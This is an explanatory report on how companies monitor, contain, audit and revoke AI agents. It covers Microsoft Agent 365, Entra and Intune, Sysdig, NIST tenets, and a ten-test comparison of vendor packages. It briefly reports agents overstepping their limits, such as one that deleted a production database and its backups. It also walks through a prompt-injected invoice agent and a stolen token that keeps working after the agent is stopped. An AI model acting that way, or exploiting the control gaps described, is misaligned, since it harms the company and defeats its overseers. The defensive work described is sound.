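Defender looks for agents it recognises on Windows computers. Microsoft's preview documentation lists command-line agents such as Claude Code and Codex, desktop apps, code editors, editor extensions and OpenClaw. Defender also finds the settings for MCP servers and maps each agent to its device, its user and the resources that user can reach. It counts one agent for each combination of user, device and agent type, so if someone runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender shows a single entry, which may cover both harmless and risky jobs.

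An agent that Defender doesn't recognise, such as a short script an employee wrote to call a model, can go unnoticed. Agent 365 can also inspect network traffic from agents on user devices for unapproved AI services, which may reveal some of these agents.

An administrator connects another company's platform once, and Agent 365 copies that platform's agents into the registry with their owners and tools. In its update of 17 November, Microsoft (2026) reports that agents on platforms from Salesforce, Amazon, Google, Databricks, Snowflake, Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle, SAP, ServiceNow and UiPath are receiving Entra identities. This feature is in preview, and Microsoft expects to finish rolling it out in December. On some platforms, administrators can also see what each agent was asked, what it did and whether it succeeded. Microsoft reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million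 agents since May, but that figure doesn't show how many of them anyone supervises.

In Microsoft Entra, an agent's *owner* handles its technical administration, while its *sponsor* is accountable for its purpose and for deciding how long it should exist. If the sponsor leaves the company, the software can transfer the role automatically, but the new sponsor may not yet know what the agent does.

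### Sending rules to every device

Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) describes how to respond when the security team finds an unwanted agent. The administrator adds the installed program's identifier to a *software compliance policy*. Intune then marks every targeted device that has the program as noncompliant, and Entra can refuse those devices access to company systems until the user uninstalls the program.

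This is a blunt measure, because the whole device loses access even while the agent is idle. It also doesn't cover every agent that Defender can find. In the current preview, administrators can't select editor extensions, standalone programs or npm packages (a common format for command-line tools) in the compliance policy. For example, Defender may find Claude Code as an editor extension, which administrators can't select.

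For approved agents, Intune has a *containment policy* that limits the access an agent can request when it creates an MXC container. For example, an administrator could make the incoming invoices read-only and deny access to the payroll folder. If a developer's own policy specifies more access than this allows, Windows refuses to create the container and returns the reason to the agent, so that it can request less. The containment policy applies only to agents that use MXC. At first, it covers only process containers and agents that Defender identifies, starting with GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex CLI, so it would not yet cover an invoice agent in a session container.

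| Part of Agent 365 | Latest status found, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registry and management of agents that act for users or in the background | Generally available since May |
| Network limits for agents on user devices | Generally available since May |
| Discovery of local agents through Defender | Preview |
| Software compliance policy | Public preview |
| Containment policy for MXC | Rolling out for supported agents |
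| Entra identities for agents on connected platforms | Preview, due to finish rolling out in December |
| Continuously updated risk rating for each agent | Preview |

In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026) reviewed the conference's announcements on Intune and related Windows products and found that almost all were previews or private previews. He treats the private previews as signs of Microsoft's direction, not as features to include in a rollout plan. A company that wants central control this year would still have to build some of it or buy it elsewhere.

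Sysdig, a cloud security company, released a rival product, Sysdig AI Defense, on 5 November. It builds its inventory of agents from what it observes while they run and traces each one to an accountable person, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026). It covers agents including Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, on employees' computers and cloud systems. It checks each action against the company's policy, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for the user's approval. If a forbidden action gets through, the product kills the process.

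Microsoft already controls the sign-in system and device settings at many companies, so it can cut off a whole laptop or withdraw an agent's identity. Sysdig watches the operating system's kernel and the harness, and compares what the agent intended with what ran. Sysdig claims that the kernel runs about seven processes for each action an agent writes in its own log, so a team relying on that log alone would miss much of the detail. Neither company's announcement gives a rate of attacks stopped.

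### What to record

An audit record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct an action. OpenAI lists the minimum contents, which for one payment by the invoice agent could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 November, 10:21:07 | When did it happen? |
| Initiating person | clerk-17 | Who asked for the work? |
| Agent | invoice-agent, version 3.2, laptop FIN-044 | Which program acted, and where? |
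| Task | T-881, pay twelve selected invoices | What was the agent supposed to do? |
| Tool | pay_invoice, order 118, 2,400 euros | What did it try to do? |
| Destination | Accounting system, supplier account ending in 07 | Which system and recipient did it affect? |
| Policy decision | Allowed by rule set 14: order open, amount and account match | Why did the gateway let it through? |
| Approval | clerk-17 approved the list of twelve at 09:58 | Who agreed, and to what? |
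| Resulting change | Payment 5531 booked, order 118 closed | What changed? |

An auditor can see from this record that the clerk approved her own request, which some companies would not allow. The accounting system should supply the last field. If its reply gets lost, the gateway can record that it allowed the payment but not whether the money left. When the gateway refuses a payment, the last field reads "none", so investigators can tell an attempted fraud from a completed one.

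No single log contains all the information needed to audit an agent's actions. OpenAI explains that the gateway's log records what the agent attempted and with what authority, the device's log records the state of the machine, and the harness's log helps explain why the agent acted. Each log has to include the task number so that someone can match the entries. The harness's log also needs a copy that the agent can't edit, since a hijacked agent might alter the original.

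Packaged products supply many of the fields. Microsoft's data-protection service, Purview, logs agents' interactions, and Airlock Digital records commands, files, policy decisions and outcomes. But the payment number is in the accounting system, so the company still has to add the task number to that system's log or match the entries by time.

Matching records by time may not identify which payment the agent made if it uses the clerk's login and she pays an invoice herself in the same minute. A kernel record on the laptop can separate the agent's processes from hers, but the accounting system logs both payments under her name.

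Logging every PDF and prompt in full would create a second copy of the supplier list and the bank details, which anyone investigating incidents could read. OpenAI recommends keeping references and decisions while removing or protecting sensitive content. The record above identifies the order and includes the last digits of the account, so an investigator with the proper permission can look up the rest. Some products, including Airlock Digital's, also have a model summarise the sessions. Instructions hidden in a logged PDF could reach that model too, so it should have no tools.

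### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

Ending an agent's process doesn't revoke its tokens, and a process whose tokens have been revoked may keep working with files it has already opened or with another credential. OpenAI therefore treats stopping and revoking as separate operations and advises companies to prepare for both.

In the following example, the invoice agent holds a payment token that is valid for 60 minutes, much longer than the few minutes recommended for agents. The agent has passed six of the invoices to a second agent, which runs on a cloud service and has its own identity and token. A malicious program has copied the first agent's token from the laptop.

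| Time | Event | Invoice agent's process | Its token | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The invoice agent gets its token | Running | Valid until 11:00 | Not started |
| 10:05 | It passes on six invoices | Running | Valid | Paying, with a token valid until 11:05 |
| 10:12 | An analyst kills the process | Stopped | Valid | Paying |
| 10:15 | The analyst disables the agent's identity | Stopped | Valid, but not renewable | Paying |
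| 10:20 | The accounting system rejects all tokens for task T-881, and the cloud service stops the second agent | Stopped | Rejected | Stopped |

If the analyst had gone home at 10:12, the thief could have used the copied token for another 48 minutes, making payments of up to 5,000 euros each. The token would have kept working because the accounting system checks its signature and expiry time but does not check each request with the authorization server. A token that requires proof of a matching private key would be useless to the thief if the key stayed on the laptop, but the second agent would have continued in either case.

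Entra's "Disable agent" command corresponds to the step at 10:15. It blocks users from the agent and prevents the agent from receiving tokens (*Manage Agent Identities End User*, 2026). A sponsor can use it without waiting for an administrator, but only an owner or administrator can switch the agent back on. This is sensible because stopping an agent by mistake usually does less harm than restarting one by mistake.

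Revoking tokens already issued requires another mechanism, *continuous access evaluation*, which notifies a service of events such as a disabled account so that it can refuse a token before the token expires. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that this can cut off a disabled program within minutes instead of the usual 60 to 90. It works only for certain programs and only for access to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's own business data. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that agent identities use the same underlying type of account as these programs. Similar protection for agents is therefore plausible but not established. An accounting system from another company would need its own way of rejecting a token early.

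Detecting a hijacked agent doesn't automatically revoke its access. Microsoft warns that Entra can mark an agent as high-risk and still issue it tokens, unless the company has set up a policy that blocks high-risk agents. Microsoft also recommends running such policies in report-only mode first to see what they would block. If an administrator then forgets to switch to enforcement, the policy will keep reporting high-risk agents without blocking them.

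Deleting agents is a poor emergency measure. Entra creates agent identities from templates called *blueprints*, and Microsoft says Entra may take hours or days to clean up those identities after someone deletes their blueprint. Locking the clerk's laptop is not enough either. Help Net Security's *Microsoft previews remote lock for lost or stolen Windows devices* (2026) notes that the lock takes effect only when the laptop next contacts Intune, and that it leaves the laptop on the network and the user's credentials valid elsewhere.

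The team should revoke only what it must to contain the problem. Cancelling task T-881 leaves the invoice agent available to other clerks, while disabling the agent's identity stops it for everyone. If the agent had borrowed the clerk's login, the team would have to suspend her account, which would also stop her own work.

### Responding to an incident

People often react too slowly to prevent an agent from doing damage. ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?* mentions an agent at the software company PocketOS that deleted a production database and its backups in nine seconds. The analyst in the example took twelve minutes to kill the process. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals. When an agent acts outside its role, 11% said they automatically block it, 38%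 wait for a person to approve the action and 24% only log it.

*Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports that new Microsoft features will rate each agent's risk and can automatically block its changes, require a person's involvement or shut it down. OpenAI advises limiting automatic responses to narrow measures approved in advance and leaving unclear cases to people. For the invoice agent, the company could automatically suspend payments after two attempts to pay an unknown account but let the agent continue to read and match invoices, so that a false alarm would only delay some payments.

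OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Suppose the agent has paid 2,400 euros to an attacker and emailed out the supplier list. The team stops both agents, then contains the problem by rejecting the task's tokens and blocking the outside address. To recover, it asks the bank to recall the payment and checks every supplier record the agents changed. Afterwards it adds the malicious PDF to its tests.

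The bank may not get the money back, and nobody can undo the disclosure of the supplier list. Central management only shortens the time an agent has to do more harm, so payments to new accounts and mass disclosures need a check before they happen. Backups should require credentials that no agent holds, which might have saved PocketOS's backups.

OpenAI also recommends running drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. For the invoice agent, the team could submit a harmless test payment every few seconds, press the stop button and record when the accounting system last accepts a payment. If the system is still accepting payments 48 minutes later, the team knows that the button ends the agent's process but doesn't immediately revoke its access.

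## What a packaged system would have to provide

A drill with the stop button shows clearly whether the accounting system stops accepting payments in time. A company choosing a packaged system needs an equally clear test for every other control, because a word like "governed" in a product announcement can describe very different controls.

In October, NIST set out its own requirements as ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets call for each agent to have its own accountable identity, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and a record it can't alter. NIST adds that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy requires combining several tenets. But these are principles, and a vendor could claim to follow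 all ten without proving it.

### Ten requirements and their tests

| Requirement | Test with the invoice agent | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A distinct agent principal | The clerk and her agent each pay one invoice in the same minute | The accounting system's log shows which of them made each payment |
| 2. No access by default | A new agent without any grant tries shared folders, outside addresses and the accounting system | Every attempt fails |
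| 3. Grants that expire with the task | The agent pays the last of twelve invoices, then tries to read the folder and pay again | Both attempts fail, although the agent is still running |
| 4. One policy for files, network, tools and cloud services | An administrator forbids the supplier list once, and the agent tries to get it as a file, through a tool, over the network and from cloud storage | All four attempts fail |
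| 5. Credentials the model never sees | The company gives the package the accounting system's key, then searches the model's context and the whole sandbox for it | The key appears nowhere |
| 6. Limits on delegation | The agent passes the same twelve invoices to two other agents, and each tries to pay all of them and one more | The accounting system books exactly those twelve payments |
| 7. Approval outside the agent's reach | The agent tries to click "approve", reuse an old approval and change a payment after approval | Only the approver can release a payment, and only the approved version runs |
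| 8. Attributable records | Someone with full control of the agent's machine deletes its logs, and an auditor then investigates one payment | The auditor can still identify the clerk, the agent, the task, the rule and the result |
| 9. Prompt revocation | The company cancels the task while two agents submit a test payment every second | The accounting system accepts none after a set delay, such as 60 seconds |
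| 10. Safe behaviour when a check fails | The company disconnects the policy service, then the approval service, then the log | No payment goes through unchecked or unrecorded |

Most of these tests should use a simple script in place of the model. Zhou and Zhang point out that a normal run can leave excessive permissions unused, so an agent's good behavior shows little about what its controls would have allowed. A well-trained model may also refuse to try a forbidden folder, which makes a weak sandbox look strong. A system fails a requirement if it leaves even one route open, since an attacker needs only one.

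A system can pass the approval test and still cause approval fatigue. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* describes a NIST post from August that mentions a "flight plan" as one remedy. People approve the plan beforehand, and the plan then limits what the agent may do.

The auditor should investigate an old payment as well as a recent one. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, mentions a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police and that went undetected for 72 days. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have had the records to investigate it.

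When two clerks' tasks use the same checking agent, revocation has to be selective. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a research system in which the shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. If the first clerk cancels her task, the checking agent can keep working for the second.

Stopping every payment when a check fails also has a drawback. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the authorisation vendor Permit.io, describes the choice as halting critical work or accepting the risk of unchecked actions. It also warns that attackers can exploit outdated permissions in systems that check permissions only at startup. After an outage, the gateway should therefore recheck waiting payments before releasing them.

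If the connection drops after the agent submits a payment but before it receives a reply, cancelling the task prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the request as unresolved and checking the accounting system for the outcome. Until the outcome is known, the gateway has to keep the amount reserved, which could block legitimate work.

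### How the available packages compare

Buyers have little help comparing products. Stevie Bergman of NIST said in May that organisations adopting these systems need to be equipped to judge which one suits their purposes, according to GovCIO Media's *As agentic AI emerges NIST rethinks how standards keep up*.

The grades below come from vendors' documentation and press accounts, so a live test could change any of them. "Met" means the documented design should pass the test for everything the package covers. "Partly met" means it should pass for only some agents or routes, or depends on a preview. "Not documented" means the published descriptions don't show whether the package would pass.

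| Requirement | MXC | Agent 365, with Entra and Intune | Docker Sandboxes | Sysdig AI Defense | MCP authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distinct principal | Partly met | Partly met | Not documented | Not documented | Partly met |
| 2. No access by default | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not documented | Partly met |
| 3. Expiry with the task | Partly met | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not met |
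| 4. One policy | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| 5. Hidden credentials | Not met | Not documented | Met | Not documented | Not documented |
| 6. Delegation limits | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Partly met |
| 7. Separate approval | Not documented | Partly met | Not documented | Partly met | Partly met |
| 8. Attributable records | Partly met | Partly met | Not documented | Partly met | Not documented |
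| 9. Prompt revocation | Not documented | Partly met | Not documented | Partly met | Not documented |
| 10. Safe failure | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Partly met | Partly met |
| Date of evidence | October 2026 | November 2026 | Undated | November 2026 | July 2026 |

Only one of the 50 grades, for Docker's credential proxy, is "met". Another 23 are "not documented", and a buyer could settle many of those by asking the vendor for a demonstration. Delegation has the most gaps, with four of the five packages graded "not documented".

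Some of the partial grades could improve soon, such as MXC's on the first requirement once Entra can distinguish local agents from users. Others, such as Agent 365's on revocation, also depend on changes in the accounting system.

MCP authorization is a protocol, so it isn't designed to control files or kill processes. Narrower packages, such as Codex's Windows sandbox and the label checks in Microsoft's Agent Framework, would also leave most rows empty. A company can combine packages, such as Varlock's credential proxy and MXC, but it then has to do some custom work to make both follow the same task grant and expire together.

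### The invoice task in a complete system

Suppose a vendor sold a system that passed all ten tests. The clerk's task would still depend on decisions that the vendor can't make:

| Step | What the package does | What the company must decide |
|---|---|---|
| The company registers the agent | Creates an identity and an account without access to company data | Who is responsible for the agent, and which jobs it may do |
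| The clerk selects twelve invoices | Grants read access to those files, then payment rights once someone approves the list | Whether the clerk may approve her own list |
| The agent reads the PDFs | Extracts order numbers and amounts in a sandbox without a network connection | Which data is confidential |
| The agent requests a payment | Compares the order, the amount and the account with company records | The 5,000-euro limit, and what counts as a match |
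| One PDF contains new bank details | Blocks the payment and shows an approver both accounts | Who calls the supplier to confirm |
| The document-signing subscription is about to lapse | Holds the renewal and notifies someone | Who may accept a contract, and up to what value |
| The policy service goes down | Stops all payments | Who may make urgent payments by hand |
| The task ends | Revokes access and stores the records | How long to keep the records, and who may read them |

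Zhou and Zhang suggest granting access in stages, as in the second row. The agent first gets enough access to work out a plan, and any further access needs separate approval.

A vendor could supply defaults for some entries in the third column. But if a supplier adds 12 euros for delivery, an exact-match rule blocks the invoice, and someone has to decide whether a small difference is acceptable. If the tolerance is 50 euros, a dishonest supplier can add 49 euros to every invoice. The vendor can't tell whether that would cost the company more than checking each difference by hand.

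A packaged system is even less able to supply a default for who may sign contracts. It can provide a field for the approver's name and enforce what the company enters, but the authority to sign comes from the company's own rules. In a report on AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) likewise describe responsibility for agent risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects.

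### How restrictions get lost between systems

The hardest technical problem is the fourth requirement. The clerk states one restriction, but each system that has to enforce it uses different terms:

| Place | Typical form of the restriction | What may get lost |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | "Pay these twelve if they match" | Nothing yet, though "match" is vague |
| The gateway's policy | Twelve order numbers, with amounts and accounts from company records | The limit of one payment per order |
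| The access token | `payments:create`, valid for ten minutes | The orders, amounts and accounts |
| The payment tool | An order number, an amount and an account | Side effects, such as a confirmation email to the supplier |
| The file permission | Read access to the incoming folder | Which twelve PDFs the agent needs, and for what purpose |

Each part can follow its own rules while the whole system allows too much. Here, the accounting system correctly accepts the token as genuine. If it receives no other information about the task, it would also accept the token for a payment to an attacker.

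Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a formula. Let *P* be the approved policy and *M(P)* the credentials and rules that implement it. *E(M(P))* is the set of all effects that these controls allow, whether or not the agent ever causes them. The function *α* describes those effects in the policy's own terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The system preserves the restriction if

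*α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧*

In the example, ⟦*P*⟧ contains twelve payments, one of them for 2,400 euros to the supplier's account ending in 07. With the general token above and only a 5,000-euro limit in the accounting system, *E(M(P))* also contains a payment of 2,400 euros to the account ending in 52. That payment isn't in ⟦*P*⟧, so the system fails the test even if the agent never attempts it. An implementation must not allow anything the policy doesn't, though it may be stricter and block some useful work.

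Checking each payment separately can't enforce "one payment per order", because two identical payments for order 118 would each look acceptable. The sets must therefore contain whole sequences of actions.

Software can check the formula automatically under three conditions. The policy and the descriptions of each tool's effects must use a logical language simple enough for a program to decide every case. The function *α* must include every resource that a call might reach, even if that makes it too cautious. The agent must have no way around the controls, so it can't have an unrestricted command line.

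The second condition is difficult to meet because a tool's arguments don't reveal everything it does. Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, which list the resources a tool may access, what it may change, what data it may send and to whom. A contract for the payment tool would have to include the confirmation email, or the check could miss a leak. The check could also block legitimate payments if the contract listed effects that the tool can't produce.

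Someone also has to keep the contracts up to date. For remote services whose code a company can't inspect, Zhou and Zhang suggest combining the service's published interface with sandbox trial runs, records of outgoing data and checks on the results. They present this as a research direction, so a buyer can't expect it in a product yet.

A file's name may lead to a different file by the time the agent opens it. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a research system that identifies the actual file before deciding whether to allow access and checks again when the agent uses it. A package could also copy the twelve PDFs into a temporary folder and give the agent access only to that folder. Neither method restricts the agent to comparing the invoices with their orders, so network limits and data labels have to prevent other uses.

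Existing standards could pass more of the clerk's restriction to the accounting system. According to @IT, NIST's August post names Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for detailed permissions, and AuthZEN, a common interface to an external policy service. With Rich Authorization Requests, a token could include the order number, the maximum amount and the account. With AuthZEN, the accounting system could request a decision from the gateway's policy service. The accounting system still has to interpret the fields and act on them, and both systems have to define "supplier" the same way.

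Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with Android, where permissions apply at a stable boundary between apps and protected services such as the camera. Browser agents lack such a boundary, but they see promise in a system called ceLLMate, which applies rules to the web requests that an agent's clicks produce. The system relies on each website's developers to explain what these requests do, such as which one makes a payment.

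### Standards work and government guidance

NIST launched its main programme on agents in February. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes plans for voluntary guidelines that support industry-led standards, work on protocols that let different agents work together, and research into agent identity and security tests. The NIST centre behind the initiative is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

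NIST also plans security control overlays for agents. An overlay adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. NIST published the concept in August 2025, but by 20 October 2026 it had listed no draft of either overlay. The only outline it had released covers predictive AI.

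The identity project that Booth and colleagues proposed is also at an early stage. By mid-November, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), offered a summary of the comments and a collection of resources, and the centre was still asking for feedback. According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten tenets.

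On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is still examining how logging should change for AI incidents.

National cybersecurity agencies published general advice sooner. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, the risks it covers include those from an agent's components and its connections to other systems. Two of its recommendations, as summarised in A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, are to build in security controls from the outset and to start with lower-risk tasks. The company could, for example,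 have the invoice agent match invoices for several months before letting it pay any.

On 16 October, NIST and the two American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, mainly for organisations that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices include least privilege, strict lists of network destinations and ways to stop agents quickly. The agencies also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. They treat actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so the malicious PDF would not count as a control incident, but an unrequested contract renewal might.

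None of these projects certifies products. A company that buys a package this year still has to test it.

### Whether to set standards now

Some argue that early standards would lock in designs before anyone knows which are best. Anthropic's filing, which is cautious about product-layer standards, comes close to this view. The OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a gap between the detailed permissions agents need and an identity infrastructure that is "still maturing", but it doesn't argue for delay.

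Designs can change quickly. Microsoft revised the folder permissions for Windows agent accounts so soon that a standard based on the first preview would have been out of date within weeks.

The other side replies that companies keep making mistakes with known solutions. NIST wrote in its August post that many of the identity problems with agents have plagued identity systems for decades. Bengio and colleagues conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* warns that without standards, vendors will build proprietary designs that can't work together and leave gaps in audits.

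Each argument is stronger for some controls than for others. Few of the sources above dispute that an agent should have its own identity, short-lived credentials and a log it can't edit. AWS's *Design principles* give customers of Amazon's cloud similar advice about identities and credentials. Predicting which permissions a task will need is much less settled, as Noyan's results showed, and so are controls for groups of agents. Bengio and colleagues similarly separate principles that are ready for shared standards from those that still need research.

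It would therefore make sense to standardise the tests before the designs. A standard could require that a task make no payments more than 60 seconds after it is cancelled, and let vendors choose between short-lived tokens and a live check of every request. It could also specify the data that systems exchange, such as the agent's name and the task number. Waiting for better research on permission prediction wouldn't improve either the tests or the data specification much.

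The promise that standards will be voluntary is only partly reassuring, because Mondaq expects NIST's guidance to become a de facto standard. That would make early mistakes harder to correct.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare instructions that an agent finds while working to scripts that a web page loads from elsewhere. Browsers control these scripts with separate rules that cover who may supply a script, which data it can read and whether it has changed since the developer approved it. However, a website's owner chooses which scripts to include, whereas an agent often finds new instructions whose source is hard to establish. A standard for agents could therefore use layered rules, but it couldn't simply copy the browser's.

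### Lock-in, shared flaws and false assurance

A company that keeps its agents' identities, rules and logs in one vendor's products may find it expensive to leave. Open formats reduce this problem, and AuthZEN could let a company change its policy service without rewriting every connected application. But a rule that relies on a feature only one vendor offers will be hard to move. Before buying, the company could export its rules and records and try to rebuild the invoice task with another product. Systems built in-house have a similar weakness if only two engineers understand them.

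A flaw in a widely used package such as MXC can affect many companies at once. One update can repair every copy, but only if customers install it promptly. A flaw in a company's own gateway, by comparison, may go unnoticed for years. The October practices tell organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so an agent may exploit a flaw in the package without an attacker's involvement. The company should therefore keep at least one important limit outside the package, such as the accounting system's own payment limit.

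False assurance is harder to deal with. A company may see a long list of controls and not check what it omits. In TechRadar, the executive from Mitiga, which sells security services, objects that the October practices name the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor, but leave out identities and tokens. An organisation could monitor all four layers and still miss a stolen token used from somewhere else.

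Published tests with clear results make such gaps easier to find, provided the company runs them on its own installation and repeats them after every update. Even then, the tests check only the controls. Suppose a supplier sends a genuine invoice for goods it never delivered. The order, amount and account all match, so a system that passes all ten tests will pay it unless the company also requires confirmation from the warehouse.
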